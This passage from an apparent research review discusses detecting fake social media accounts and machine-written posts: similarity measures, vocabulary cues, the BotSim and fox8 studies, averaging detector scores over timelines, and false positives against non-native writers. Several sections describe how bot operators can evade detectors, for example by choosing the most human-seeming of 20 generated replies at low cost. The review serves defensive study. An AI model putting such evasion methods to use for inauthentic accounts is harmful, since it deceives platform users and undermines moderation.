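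Part of this similarity comes from answering the same request. Jiang and colleagues used the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, 0.1 to 0.2, as their reference point. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) instead measured answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of pairs exceeded 0.8. In Jiang and colleagues' data, pairs of answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. The answers are therefore more alike than a shared request alone would make them, but by less than the original comparison suggested.

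It is also unclear whether people would give more varied answers than the models. In Schaeffer and colleagues' sample, 80.5% of the models' metaphors for time involved a river, but people have compared time to a river since antiquity. The researchers tried to collect human answers for comparison but gave up because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

They also found that answers to different requests had an average similarity of 0.111 when they came from the same model and 0.109 when they came from different models. A detector that uses these embeddings therefore could not group accounts by the model behind them if the accounts wrote about unrelated subjects.

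Similar text should help a defender most when many accounts work from the same instruction. *How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations* (2025) used a model to write Reddit comments about the 2016 US election in place of real users. The comments tended to be more alike when the model was instructed to support or oppose a candidate than when it was given other instructions. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) simulated a political campaign with ten agents as operators and 40 as ordinary users. The operators' posts became more similar when the operators knew who their teammates were, although nobody told them how to coordinate.

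A defender who can guess the instruction given to a language model can generate texts from it and check whether a suspect text resembles them. *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (2025) applies this idea to scientific peer review, where the defender has the paper under review. One version of the test flagged 71.4% of the reviews written by OpenAI's GPT-4o and wrongly flagged 1.1% of human reviews. At the same false-positive rate, it flagged 53.1% of reviews by Google's Gemini. Social media posts are far shorter than reviews and their instructions are harder to guess, though with a reply the defender can at least see the post it answers.

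However, this method detects the use of a model, and many honest people use one. Two strangers who ask the same chatbot for a comment on the same news story may publish near-identical opinions. This is a problem for coordination detectors because they are most useful in conversations where everybody is discussing one event. Platforms could add to the problem by ranking feeds by votes. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026) reports that agents' wording became more similar when they read a feed ranked by other agents' votes, on every topic tested.

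There is little sign yet that the growth of model-written text has made ordinary online writing more uniform. Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, compared Trustpilot reviews from 2023 and 2024 in the weeks before and after OpenAI released new models or cut its prices. They expected unverified reviews, which are easier to fake, to become more alike than reviews by confirmed customers. They measured how close each review's embedding was to its group's average and found no statistically significant change.

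That is weak evidence against sameness, because few reviews seem to have changed. The share of one-star reviews among unverified reviews rose by only 0.34 percentage points relative to verified ones. Even if a model had written all of the extra reviews in nearly the same words, they would hardly have changed the group's average similarity. Trustpilot had also already removed the reviews it judged to be fake, about 6% of the total.

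Moltbook is a rough example of a real site written by models. After removing exact duplicates, Holtz found that pairs of messages had an average word overlap of 0.041, and that only 0.20% of the sampled pairs exceeded 0.5. The agents belonged to many different owners, and their wording varied apart from the copied templates. But the paraphrase in the phone example also has a word overlap of only 0.06 with the original, so these figures can't show whether the agents were making the same points in different words. A defender would have to regularly measure the semantic similarity of ordinary posts on each platform to know how similar two accounts must be before the resemblance is suspicious.

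## Poor vocabulary and re-sharing as cues

The three signs of a like-farm account were repeated comments, a poor vocabulary and frequent re-sharing. Ikram and colleagues measured the last two for each account separately. A language model can give an account a good vocabulary, but the account must still make the shares that a client has paid for.

### What richness and readability scores reward

Lexical richness is the number of different words an account uses divided by the total number of words. An account scores higher the less it repeats words. The measure doesn't depend on meaning, so a string of different words picked at random from a dictionary would get the maximum score of 1.

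Vocabulary richness, the ratio of distinct words to total words, falls as a text gets longer because a few common words make up much of the text in any language and writers return to their favourite subjects. Every word in a ten-word post may be different, but by the hundredth post "the", "is" and "my" have each appeared dozens of times, and each repeat raises the total without adding a new word. The raw ratio is therefore a fair comparison only between texts of similar length.

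One partial correction is LogTTR:

LogTTR = log(number of different words) / log(total number of words)

LogTTR calculated from the like-farm averages is about 0.95 for ordinary accounts and between 0.88 and 0.92 for the six farm orders. The farms' vocabulary was therefore probably poorer, even allowing for the fact that BoostLikes and MammothSocials accounts wrote more. These values are rough because they come from averages over accounts and because LogTTR still falls slowly with length.

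Readability formulas don't measure meaning either. Longer words and sentences raise the Automated Readability Index and lower the Flesch score. When a farm worker pastes "nice pic", the text gets an unusual score on both. A language model writes complete sentences with an ordinary mixture of words, so its text scores in or near the normal range without any effort by the operator.

### Model-written posts compared with human posts

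The closest comparison on social media comes from Moltbook, the site where only AI agents post. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (Goyal, Pal and colleagues, 2026) compared five of its communities with the Reddit communities of the same name over two weeks in early 2026, using about 74,000 texts by agents and 190,000 by people. The last two rows of the table give shares of all words.

| Measure | Agents' posts | Human posts | Agents' comments | Human comments |
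|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical richness | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Number of words | 224 | 230 | 74 | 45 |
| Average word length | 5.0 | 4.4 | 5.1 | 4.3 |
| Coleman–Liau index | 16.1 | 7.5 | 14.1 | 6.8 |
| Negative emotion words | 1.0% | 2.9% | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| "I" and similar words | 1.8% | 6.6% | 1.3% | 2.5% |

Agents' and people's posts were almost the same length and had equally rich vocabulary. The agents' comments had slightly less rich vocabulary, but they were much longer, which could explain the difference. The gap in the like-farm data, where ordinary accounts had a richness of 0.70 and farm accounts between 0.49 and 0.59, does not appear here.

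Farm accounts used shorter words than ordinary users, while the agents used longer ones. A classifier that learned to associate short words with farms would not flag the agents based on word length.

Agents' posts also score as harder to read on the Coleman–Liau index, which estimates the school grade needed to read a text, but the size of the gap is misleading. The 8.6-grade difference is only 0.37 of the typical spread, so the spread must be about 23 grades, which is more than ordinary prose varies. Some posts probably contain long links or strings of code that the formula counts as very long words, as may have happened with the like-farm scores.

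Goyal and colleagues also trained a classifier that distinguished agents' texts from human ones with 95% accuracy. They caution that it separates Moltbook from Reddit and would not necessarily find model-written text on a site full of people. The Moltbook agents also weren't trying to pass as human. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) describes agents given personas that replied to real Reddit posts. Their comments averaged 36 words, versus 34 for people and 68 on Moltbook. The comments were still less toxic than human ones, but more toxic than those on Moltbook.

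*Are LLM-Powered Social Media Bots Realistic?* (Ng and Carley, 2025) also reports flat emotion in generated tweets. The study used an OpenAI model to simulate about 46,000 accounts on X and compared their 77,000 tweets with measurements from some 200 million real accounts. The simulated tweets averaged 0.003 positive words each, against about 3 in human tweets. But they contained nearly twice as many first-person pronouns as human tweets, whereas the Moltbook agents used far fewer. Pronoun use seems to depend on the instructions given to the model, so it would be a poor general cue.

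Studies of longer texts disagree about whether language models use a more varied vocabulary than people. In *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025), which did not use social media posts, the models' texts averaged 466 words, 249 of them different, and the human texts averaged 273 words, 131 of them different. Vocabulary richness was about 0.54 for the models and 0.48 for the humans, even though the models' texts were longer, which should have lowered their score. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) used a measure less sensitive to length and found diversity 32% higher in model-written texts than in matching human ones. However, the survey *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025) reports that nearly all the studies it covers, with two exceptions, found model-written text much less diverse. Most of the studies it cites for this are from 2023,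 so the use of older models may partly explain the disagreement.

Another part of the explanation may be how much text each study pooled. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) had models reply to election tweets in place of 1,186 real X users, then measured vocabulary richness (LogTTR) as they pooled more and more replies. The models' vocabulary was usually richer than the humans' in small pools but poorer in large ones, because the models kept reusing the same words. Showing the model some of the user's past tweets narrowed the gap.

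Poor vocabulary has mostly vanished as a cue for single accounts, and on some measures the cue has reversed. A timeline of 76 short posts is a fairly small sample, so a poor vocabulary might still show if a platform pooled the posts of several hundred accounts. It would then be evidence about the group, and the platform would need some other reason to pool those accounts.

Retraining a classifier to suspect a rich vocabulary and long words would be risky because it would flag people who write well. It would also flag people who use a model as an editor, since *DetectRL-X* (2026), a collection of texts for testing detectors, found nearly identical diversity scores for text that models had written and text that they had only refined.

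### Two reasons for re-sharing

A farm account may share other people's posts to fill an empty timeline, or because a client has paid for the shares. Ikram and colleagues counted both kinds of share, along with outside links, in a single feature. They ordered page likes for their honeypots, and the accounts' other customers probably wanted likes too, so most of the sharing was probably done to fill timelines.

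Fake accounts can replace the filler with generated posts, and may then share fewer links than ordinary users, whereas accounts in the like-farm data shared more. Trokhymovych and colleagues had models imitate real Reddit and Telegram users, and found links in 4.2% of the human messages and 0.6% of the generated ones.

This figure is poor evidence of how often a working fake account would post links, because the models were imitating replies and had nothing to promote. Giving them the user's replies from similar conversations raised the share of messages with links from 0.3% to 0.9%. An operator can also have a script add a link after the model has written the text. A shortage of links is therefore a weak cue, and an operator who notices it can quickly correct it.

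Paid shares are harder to replace, because a client who buys them wants a particular post to spread, and an original post by the farm account doesn't do that, however good it is. The fox8 accounts used ChatGPT to write, yet 38% of their activity was retweets and quotes. Yang and Menczer found that the accounts engaged with each other through retweets and replies, and could be detected by these patterns of coordination.

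The proportion of re-shared posts is nevertheless easy to disguise. Suppose 30 of an account's 60 visible posts are shares for clients. If a model adds 240 original posts, the proportion falls from 50% to 10%, but the 30 shares remain. A detector can no longer use the proportion as a signal, but it can still check whose posts the account shared.

Genuine accounts also differ widely in how much they share. In the Telegram data that Antonakaki and Ioannidis collected, forwarded messages made up about 12% of the output of channels found by following forwarding links, but only 2.7% for the 28 channels found mainly by searching for missing perspectives, many of them news outlets. Any fixed limit on re-sharing would mostly catch channels that gather news from others. In the TeleTwin simulation, forwarded posts spread more widely than in the real data, even though the researchers had based the agents'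 forwarding rates on real channels. What accounts forward may therefore reveal a group of model-run accounts even when the amount looks normal.

### Copying features from ordinary users

In the 2017 version of their study, Ikram and colleagues made an early measurement of what happens when these cues shift. To simulate this, they replaced some of the farm accounts' feature values with those of randomly chosen ordinary users, without rewriting any posts. They ran each test ten times and recorded how far the F1 score fell.

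The F1 score fell by 1 to 8 percentage points when all the farm accounts copied one feature, and by 20 to 56 points when they copied eight. (The study's text gives 26 to 56, but its table lists a fall of 20 for AuthenticLikes' American order.) The table below subtracts these falls from the original scores. Its last column gives the F1 score of a detector that flagged every account in the test.

| Order | No copying | One feature | Four features | Eight features | Flag everyone |
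|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoostLikes, US | 98% | 97% | 93% | 56% | 45% |
| AuthenticLikes, worldwide | 98% | 96% | 93% | 51% | 50% |
| AuthenticLikes, US | 97% | 95% | 87% | 77% | 54% |
| SocialFormula, worldwide | 96% | 93% | 90% | 40% | 55% |
| SocialFormula, US | 96% | 88% | 83% | 41% | 48% |
| MammothSocials, US | 98% | 93% | 91% | 72% | 27% |

With eight features copied, the classifier did worse than a detector that flagged everyone on both SocialFormula orders, and about the same on one of the AuthenticLikes orders. Performance dropped suddenly between four and eight features, but the sets of eight included the most informative features, such as word length. The choice of features may therefore matter as much as their number, and the drop need not indicate a threshold.

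In another test, only some of the farm accounts copied ordinary users, but they copied all sixteen features. When 30% of the farm accounts did this, the F1 score was still at least 73%, but the false-positive rate rose to as much as 17%. The researchers had presumably retrained the classifier on data that included the imitators, because changing the farm accounts cannot affect how a finished classifier treats ordinary accounts. Once some accounts labelled "farm" looked exactly like ordinary ones, the classifier began to flag ordinary people. If 5% of accounts were fake, a false-positive rate of 17% would limit precision to 24% even with every fake caught.

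*Account-history features for social bot detection* (Katyal, 2026) describes a newer test of this kind on 2,432 old, hand-labelled Twitter accounts. One classifier used only simple features of each account's biography and one post, such as the number of links and hashtags. Its AUC fell from 0.842 to 0.785 when a program edited the bots' posts to have human-like numbers of links, hashtags and mentions and fewer capitals. It fell to 0.466, slightly worse than chance, when Katyal moved the feature values directly towards those of humans. Neither test used a language model.

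The two simulations are severe in one way, because they give the fake accounts real users' values, which a language model only approximates. Its words, for example, tend to be too long. But the simulations are mild in another way, because an operator could shift more than the eight features in the simulation. Thirteen of the sixteen like-farm features measure text that a model can write.

### Detectors on a simulated botnet

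In *BotSim*, Qiao, Li and colleagues (2024) studied posts that a language model actually wrote. They collected a year of activity by 1,907 real users from six news forums on Reddit, then added 1,000 accounts run by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini in a simulation, so no real user saw them. The bots' task was to spread disinformation about the war in Ukraine, the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and American politics while hiding it among comments on other news. The researchers also gave the bots realistic posting statistics and let the model choose which posts to answer.

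They tested eleven detection methods on this data and five older datasets. The table shows the accuracy of four of the methods on this data and on two older sets of Twitter accounts labelled by hand.

| What the method uses | Cresci-15 | TwiBot-20 | BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile and activity numbers (AdaBoost) | 95.9% | 85.7% | 77.5% |
| Text only (Wei and Nguyen) | 96.2% | 71.3% | 50.8% |
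| Text and profile numbers (RoBERTa) | 95.1% | 85.1% | 67.6% |
| Links between accounts as well (BotRGCN) | 98.5% | 86.8% | 89.9% |

A detector that labeled every account in BotSim-24 human would be right 65.6% of the time. The text-only method was less accurate than that, and the method that combined text with profile numbers was barely more accurate.

In the BotSim experiment, Qiao and colleagues trained every method afresh on part of each dataset, including BotSim-24, so outdated training examples can't explain the poor results. Antonakaki and Ioannidis therefore misdescribe the experiment as showing that detectors trained on older bots lose accuracy on a model-driven botnet. Two text-based methods did badly even after training on accounts from the same botnet, which is a more serious weakness than a failure to transfer from older bots would have been.

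Ng and Carley came closer to testing transfer. They ran an existing detector, about 90% accurate in earlier work, on their simulated accounts. The accounts' average bot score was 0.36, with a very wide spread, so the detector probably classified many of them as human.

The strong result for links between accounts is partly a product of how the simulation worked. The human activity was a recording, so no human ever replied to a bot, whereas people on a real platform do reply to bots that seem human. A method that examines who replies to whom could learn this artificial pattern. The researchers tested this by reversing the direction of some replies. Accuracy fell at first, then recovered once they had reversed so many that the replies formed a new artificial pattern.

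Newer detectors do much better on the same data. In *TRACE-Bot*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) report an accuracy of 97.5% on BotSim-24 and 98.5% on fox8. Their system combines activity statistics, the scores of two detectors of machine-written text, and a language model that reads the profile and posts. It also writes each account's history as a string of letters for original posts, re-shares and replies, and measures how well the string compresses, since repetitive routines compress better. Because the system treats re-sharing as part of a pattern, adding original posts would not necessarily hide a fake account.

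These figures show that BotSim's accounts differ from its real users in ways a program can learn, but not that the same system would catch a new botnet. In the fox8 test, the bots were active in 2023, but the human accounts came from collections made several years earlier, so the system could have scored well partly by recognising which period an account came from.

### The cost of copying many features

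Ikram and colleagues expected that copying many features at once would cost farms too much. A language model changes most of the text features in one step, so the harder task is making all their values match a real person's.

Ng and Carley tried to improve their instructions with general advice on tone, example tweets, or numerical targets. With examples or targets, the tweets matched human ones in reading difficulty. Emotion was harder to match. The best instructions raised the number of positive words per tweet from almost none to 0.53, compared with about 3 in human tweets.

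In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine open models write one-sentence replies in the style of real users of X, Bluesky and Reddit. When a model had only a description of the user, a trained classifier distinguished its replies from human ones with at least 85% accuracy. Giving the models examples of the user's writing and relevant past posts did the most to make replies harder to detect, and the best set-ups cut the classifier's accuracy to between 75% and 85% for the most convincing models. Training the models further on the users' own posts (fine-tuning) sometimes made replies easier to detect. Average word length became the most useful remaining clue.

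They then had each model write 20 replies to every message and kept the one that a second classifier rated most human. This typically cut detection accuracy by another 5 to 10 points, though never to the 50% expected from guessing. The chosen replies were also less similar to what the real user had said, but that would not matter to a like farm.

This method is cheap enough for a farm. At OpenAI's March 2023 price, writing 20 versions of every post on a BoostLikes timeline would cost about 10 cents, assuming that one 150-word instruction produced all 20. The total for 621 accounts would be about $63, a third of what the researchers paid for one order of likes. The operator would also need a classifier to choose among the versions. Building it takes some skill, but one classifier would serve the whole farm. The operator would still be guessing which features the platform's detector uses.

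## Detecting machine-written text across a whole timeline

Pagan and colleagues trained their classifiers to judge one reply at a time, but one short post contains little evidence about whether a model wrote it. A platform can examine an account's posts together, and an account that posts every day soon has hundreds. The like-farm classifier already did this by measuring word length and vocabulary over everything an account had written.

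### The arithmetic of averaging

A detector of machine-written text gives each post a score. Suppose that, on an invented scale, people's posts average 40 points and a language model's average 50, and that both groups' scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 12. The curves overlap heavily, and the AUC for single posts is 0.72. An analyst who labels every post scoring above 45 as machine-written will misjudge 34% of the posts in each group.

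No other rule for these scores does better. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, gives the general limit for two equally common sources:

lowest possible error = ½ × (1 − total variation)

Total variation measures how well separated two distributions are, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. Here it is 0.32, which gives the error of 34%. A better detector might find a score that separates the groups more widely, but some error remains as long as people and models can both write the same post. Collecting more posts can lower this minimum error.

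If the errors on different posts are independent, the average score of *n* posts by one account has a standard deviation of 12/√*n*, or about 2.7 points for 20 posts. The group averages are still 10 points apart, so the cut-off of 45 now misclassifies only about 3% of accounts in each group.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because someone with a plain, careful style will score a little high on every post. If ρ is the correlation between the scores of two posts by the same account, then

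standard deviation of the average = 12 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

More posts shrink the second term but not the first. The table shows the resulting AUC.

| Posts averaged | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.05 | Correlation of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.996 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.992 | 0.90 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.996 | 0.91 |

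With a correlation of 0.2, even an endless timeline is worth no more than five independent posts.

Averaging can also make a detector more likely to wrongly flag some people. If someone's posts average 47 points instead of the typical 40, the chance of landing above the cut-off is 57% for one post, 77% for the average of 20 posts and 95% for the average of 100. For a typical person, the chance falls from 34% to 3% and then almost to zero. Averaging more posts measures a person's style more precisely, but it cannot correct a detector that misclassifies that style as a machine's.

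### Imitations of real users in 17 languages

Trokhymovych and colleagues tested averaging on data they designed to be difficult. They took 73,521 messages by 6,326 real users of 36 Reddit communities and Telegram chats, and had two open models write imitations of the messages. One model had 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the other had 235 billion. Each wrote once from a description of the user alone and once from that description plus the user's five past conversations most similar to the current thread. This produced 263,594 pairs of real and generated messages.

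Both messages in a pair answer the same thread, so a detector can't tell them apart by topic. The researchers told the models to match the length of the real message, and replaced long dashes and curly quotation marks unless the user habitually typed them. They also used different users for training and testing.

They compared nine detectors. Three need no training on labelled examples: Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT use language models to measure how predictable a text is, and GECScore uses one to measure how much a text changes when its grammar is corrected. Two more, OSM-Det and a classifier built on the MultiSocial dataset, were trained on other researchers' examples. The last four were trained on the new pairs. One uses hand-made linguistic features, much as the like-farm classifier did, and the other three are adapted from existing language models (mBERT, XLM-RoBERTa and Gemma 3).

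The researchers' outside test was fox8, the Twitter botnet that Yang and Menczer identified through the refusals it posted. The table gives each detector's AUC. For the last column, they averaged the scores of all of each account's messages.

| Detector | New pairs, one message | fox8, one message | fox8, whole account |
|---|---|---|---|
| GECScore | 0.646 | 0.593 | 0.811 |
| Binoculars | 0.665 | 0.550 | 0.688 |
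| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.681 | 0.543 | 0.672 |
| OSM-Det | 0.603 | 0.620 | 0.861 |
| MultiSocial classifier | 0.700 | 0.582 | 0.744 |
| Linguistic features | 0.858 | 0.602 | 0.907 |
| mBERT | 0.961 | 0.720 | 0.989 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.964 | 0.722 | 0.941 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 0.969 | 0.714 | 0.972 |

The best detectors were nearly perfect on new messages of the kind they had trained on, but reached only 0.72 on single fox8 tweets. Part of the drop may come from the labels, because Yang and Menczer labelled accounts, not individual tweets. A detector that correctly recognised a human-written tweet on a bot's timeline would therefore be marked wrong.

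Averaging recovered most of the loss, raising mBERT's AUC from 0.720 to 0.989. With a random sample of only 20 messages from each account, mBERT reached about 0.97. The invented example above has almost the same single-post AUC, and it also reaches 0.97 with 20 posts when the correlation is 0.05. Independent errors would have given more than 0.99. If the real scores also follow bell curves, the 20 messages contained about as much evidence as ten independent ones.

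A detector's performance on single messages poorly predicts its performance on whole accounts. Gemma 3 and mBERT performed equally well on single fox8 tweets, but Gemma 3 did much worse on whole accounts. By the same rough calculation, a whole account was equivalent to about 15 independent messages for mBERT and only seven for Gemma 3, which suggests that Gemma 3 made the same mistakes throughout an account's timeline. Averaging can't make a very weak detector strong either, as Binoculars' score rose only from 0.55 on single tweets to 0.69 on whole accounts.

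The score for the hand-made linguistic features rose from 0.602 to 0.907. Such features may therefore still be of some use for detecting text from language models, if the classifier is trained on machine-written examples and given a whole timeline.

The alternative to averaging scores is to join the posts into one longer text. *PILOT* (2025), which describes a system for customising social media feeds, does this because Binoculars needs at least 64 tokens and most posts are shorter. The system skips authors with fewer than 280 characters of recent text and puts the resulting marker on every post by the others. A reader may take the marker as a judgement of a single post, when it describes the author's recent writing as a whole.

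### What makes detection harder

Shorter messages are harder to judge. On the new pairs, XLM-RoBERTa had an AUC of 0.920 for messages of up to 50 characters and 0.990 for those above 150, while Binoculars had 0.615 and 0.780. Studies of machine-written text on Reddit often exclude short texts for this reason. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) covers only texts of at least 250 tokens. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) sets a minimum of 200 characters, and reports that even with this limit Fast-DetectGPT could not reliably recognise machine-written comments. Many like-farm posts would fall below both limits, so a detector for farm accounts needs training on short messages.

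The operator's choices matter as well. The table shows the single-message AUC of three detectors on the new pairs.

| Detector | Smaller model | Larger model | Without past conversations | With past conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.727 | 0.607 | 0.681 | 0.650 |
| Linguistic features | 0.901 | 0.817 | 0.901 | 0.817 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 0.978 | 0.961 | 0.986 | 0.953 |

Using a larger model made the imitations harder to detect, as did providing examples of the user's past conversations, although XLM-RoBERTa's performance dropped only slightly. An operator who isn't imitating a particular person could still give each persona a set of invented past posts. The researchers conclude that detectors need regular retraining on the output of current models.

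They left out fine-tuning because they thought it too expensive for an operator working at scale, but it may matter more than the choices they tested. *When Detection Fails* (2025) reports a classifier that recognised social media posts from unmodified models with up to 99% accuracy but did significantly worse on posts from fine-tuned ones. Pagan and colleagues sometimes found the opposite, so the effect probably depends on the model and how the operator trains it.

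Some differences persist in more recent comparisons. *AI-generated language remains systematically distinguishable from human communication* compared replies by nine models with human replies. On Reddit, eight of the nine differed significantly from people on all or nearly all of the ten topics and emotions where differences were most common. The ninth, Apertus-8B, differed on one. A difference between group averages may be far too small to identify a single reply as machine-written, but averaging over an account's posts can reveal it if it recurs throughout them.

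The 0.989 result on fox8 is probably too optimistic for accounts active now. Trokhymovych and colleagues point out that the data was collected before generated text reached its current quality, and that its bots were relatively easy to spot because they gave themselves away. Operators who accidentally published a model's refusals are also unlikely to have worked hard on style.

The test set also contains as many bots as people. *POLAR* (2026), which uses the same data, reports 1,140 of each. If the scores are normally distributed, an AUC of 0.989 allows a recall of 90% with a false-positive rate of about 2.5%. If 5% of accounts were bots, precision would be about 65%. With only 20 messages per account, the AUC is 0.97, and precision at the same recall would be about 36%. Either precision is high enough for choosing accounts to review, but not for removing them.

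### Pooling by time and topic

Averaging over a timeline fails when each account posts only once or twice, which an operator with thousands of accounts can easily arrange. The alternative is to pool messages from different accounts.

*Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026) combines detector scores for individual messages by user, time window and topic. Grimme placed messages written by a GPT model in streams of real posts and compared several detectors on single messages. The best was based on RoBERTa, an older language model often adapted for classification. Combining its scores revealed clear patterns of small campaigns in the synthetic streams. Grimme then applied the method to posts from the 2024 US presidential election and found growing amounts of machine-written content, along with coordinated activity across users, time windows and emerging topics.

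The synthetic streams are the stronger evidence, because Grimme knew which messages belonged to the campaigns. Nobody knows this for the election posts. A rise in machine-written content during an election could come from campaigns, supporters who draft their posts with a chatbot, or both.

Pooling posts by topic works differently from pooling them by account, because most posts on a topic come from people outside the campaign. Suppose 500 people each post once about a topic in one hour, and the invented detector flags 34% of human posts and 66% of machine-written ones. It will flag about 170 of the 500 posts. If a campaign adds 100 posts, the detector will flag about 236 of the 600. If people had written all 600, it would have flagged about 204, give or take 12, so the excess stands out. A campaign that adds only 20 posts produces about six more flags than expected, which is too few to distinguish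 from chance variation.

An earlier study, *Lost in Transformation* (Grimme, Pohl and colleagues, 2023), also found that unreliable classifiers can still reveal a campaign if it spreads a large amount of artificial content at the same time. An operator can avoid this kind of detection by posting over several days, as in the slow Telegram campaigns that had low semantic similarity scores.

Pooling by topic also raises the risk of false alarms. An excess as large as the one in the example would occur by chance in about one in 400 topic-hours, so a platform that checked 10,000 of them would expect roughly 25 alarms even with no campaign present. The usual share of flagged posts varies with the subject, since people write more formally about tax law than about football. An alarm applies to a whole topic, so an analyst would still have to work out which of the 600 posts belonged to the campaign,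 using a detector that is wrong about a third of the time on single posts.

### Machine-written accounts and inauthentic accounts

Even a perfect detector of machine-written text would be a poor detector of fake accounts. Take the 1,000 accounts from the earlier example, of which 50 are fake. Suppose a language model writes the posts of 30 of the fakes, and paid workers write the posts of the other 20. Suppose also that 95 of the 950 genuine users, or 10%, have a model translate, polish or draft most of their posts. The detector would flag 125 accounts, of which 30 were fake, so its precision would be 24% and its recall 60%. If only 2% of genuine users wrote this way, precision would rise to 61%.

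The share of ordinary people who post machine-written text is uncertain. *Machines in the Crowd?* found that such text peaked at 6.3% of long comments in r/askscience, a Reddit community for science questions, in July 2023, though bots may have written some of those comments. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* found that posts from 2024 and 2025 had almost the same detector scores as posts from 2021 and 2022, so it is unclear whether the share on Reddit has grown.

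Clearer evidence comes from people who write under their own names. *Estimating the Prevalence of Generative AI Use in Medical School Application Essays* reports that GPTZero, a commercial detector, rated 12.3% of 1,000 personal essays from the 2023–2024 application cycle as probably not human-written, compared with 2.7% of essays from 2021–2022, before ChatGPT existed. Most of the increase presumably comes from applicants who used a model. These applicants were real people, so a social network that treated their writing as a sign of a fake account would be wrong.

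The usual tests of detectors include few honest people who write with a chatbot. The human tweets in the fox8 data predate ChatGPT, and the Reddit messages that Trokhymovych and colleagues used end in October 2018, so "human" in both means somebody who wrote without a language model. The false-positive rates from these tests therefore leave out honest chatbot users. A long timeline makes these users more likely to be flagged, since every post adds evidence of a model they did use.

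Detectors can also flag text by people who don't use a model, especially if they write in a second language. Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment by Weixin Liang and colleagues, who ran seven detectors on 91 English essays that non-native speakers had written for a language exam. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of the essays as machine-written. After ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary, the figure fell to 11.6%, so using a model made the essays look more human. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes the reverse test, in which ChatGPT simplified the wording of essays by American schoolchildren and the detectors flagged more of them. Many early detectors relied on how predictable a text was, and a small vocabulary makes text more predictable.

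Those detectors are now old, and the bias is not inevitable. Schnell contrasts this result with a study of essays for the Graduate Record Examination, an American test for postgraduate applicants, in which detectors built for those essays separated human from ChatGPT writing almost perfectly and did not disadvantage non-native speakers. A platform would have to achieve the same for every subject, language and kind of user, which is much harder. The detectors that Trokhymovych and colleagues built by adapting language models had AUCs above 0.9 on single messages in 16 languages, but only 0.70 to 0.73 in Chinese.

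Detectors can also mistake long human-written texts for machine-written ones. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 detectors with their standard settings on academic manuscripts by non-native speakers, half of them longer than 950 words. Among manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, which could safely be treated as human-written, Binoculars flagged almost none, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 25%, and an older RoBERTa-based detector flagged 93%. Revision by professional human editors raised Fast-DetectGPT's rate to 32% but lowered that of another detector, MAGE, from 17% to 8%. Random errors should have averaged out over texts this long, so the detectors were misjudging how these people write. Binoculars was the safest detector for these writers, but it was barely better than chance on single fox8 tweets.

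Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*, looked for a similar effect in about 60,000 Reddit posts. A detector that OpenAI released in 2019 flagged 1.9% of posts from communities for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from comparable general communities. When they cut every post to 300 words, the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%. The difference is small, the detector is out of date, and the researchers could only guess from the community whether an author was autistic. They used one post per author, so the result does not show whether the detector would repeatedly flag the same people, and averaging over timelines would harm autistic users only if the detector did that.

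People who write in a second language are probably the most likely to be wrongly flagged, because some detectors mistake their unaided English for machine-written text and they have good reason to use a model for translation. They would also find a flag hard to appeal. Chambers and Kelley note that a plagiarism checker can point to the copied source, while an AI-text detector gives only a score that nobody can check against evidence. A platform would need separate evidence that the account is fake before acting on such a score.

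## Timing, account history and shared targets

An account's posting times, age, growth, and choice of pages and posts to support can also be evidence that it is fake. Better writing does not by itself change any of these, though the operator may be able to change them in other ways.

### Gaps between posts

A script that posts on a timer leaves gaps of similar length, while people tend to post in bursts and then go to sleep. The coefficient of variation measures how uneven the gaps are:

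coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps / average gap

Here are two invented accounts that both post every four hours on average.

| Account | Gaps between posts (hours) | Average gap | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 4, 4.5, 3.5, 4, 4 | 4 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Irregular | 0.5, 1, 12, 0.5, 6 | 4 | 4.51 | 1.13 |

Dividing by the average makes busy and quiet accounts comparable. An account that posts at random moments with a constant average rate scores about 1.

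Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, applied this measure to the first fourteen days of Moltbook, the site where only AI agents post. The agents run on a framework called OpenClaw, which wakes each one on a schedule, meant to be at least four hours apart on Moltbook, to read the site and decide whether to post. An agent's owner can also prompt it to post at any time, which makes its posting less regular. Li therefore took a value below 0.5 as a sign of an agent on its schedule and a value above 1.0 as a sign of human prompting.

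Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were in the scheduled group, 54.8% in the human-prompted group and 29.9% in between. The other 46,094 agents, or 82% of the total, had posted too little to classify.

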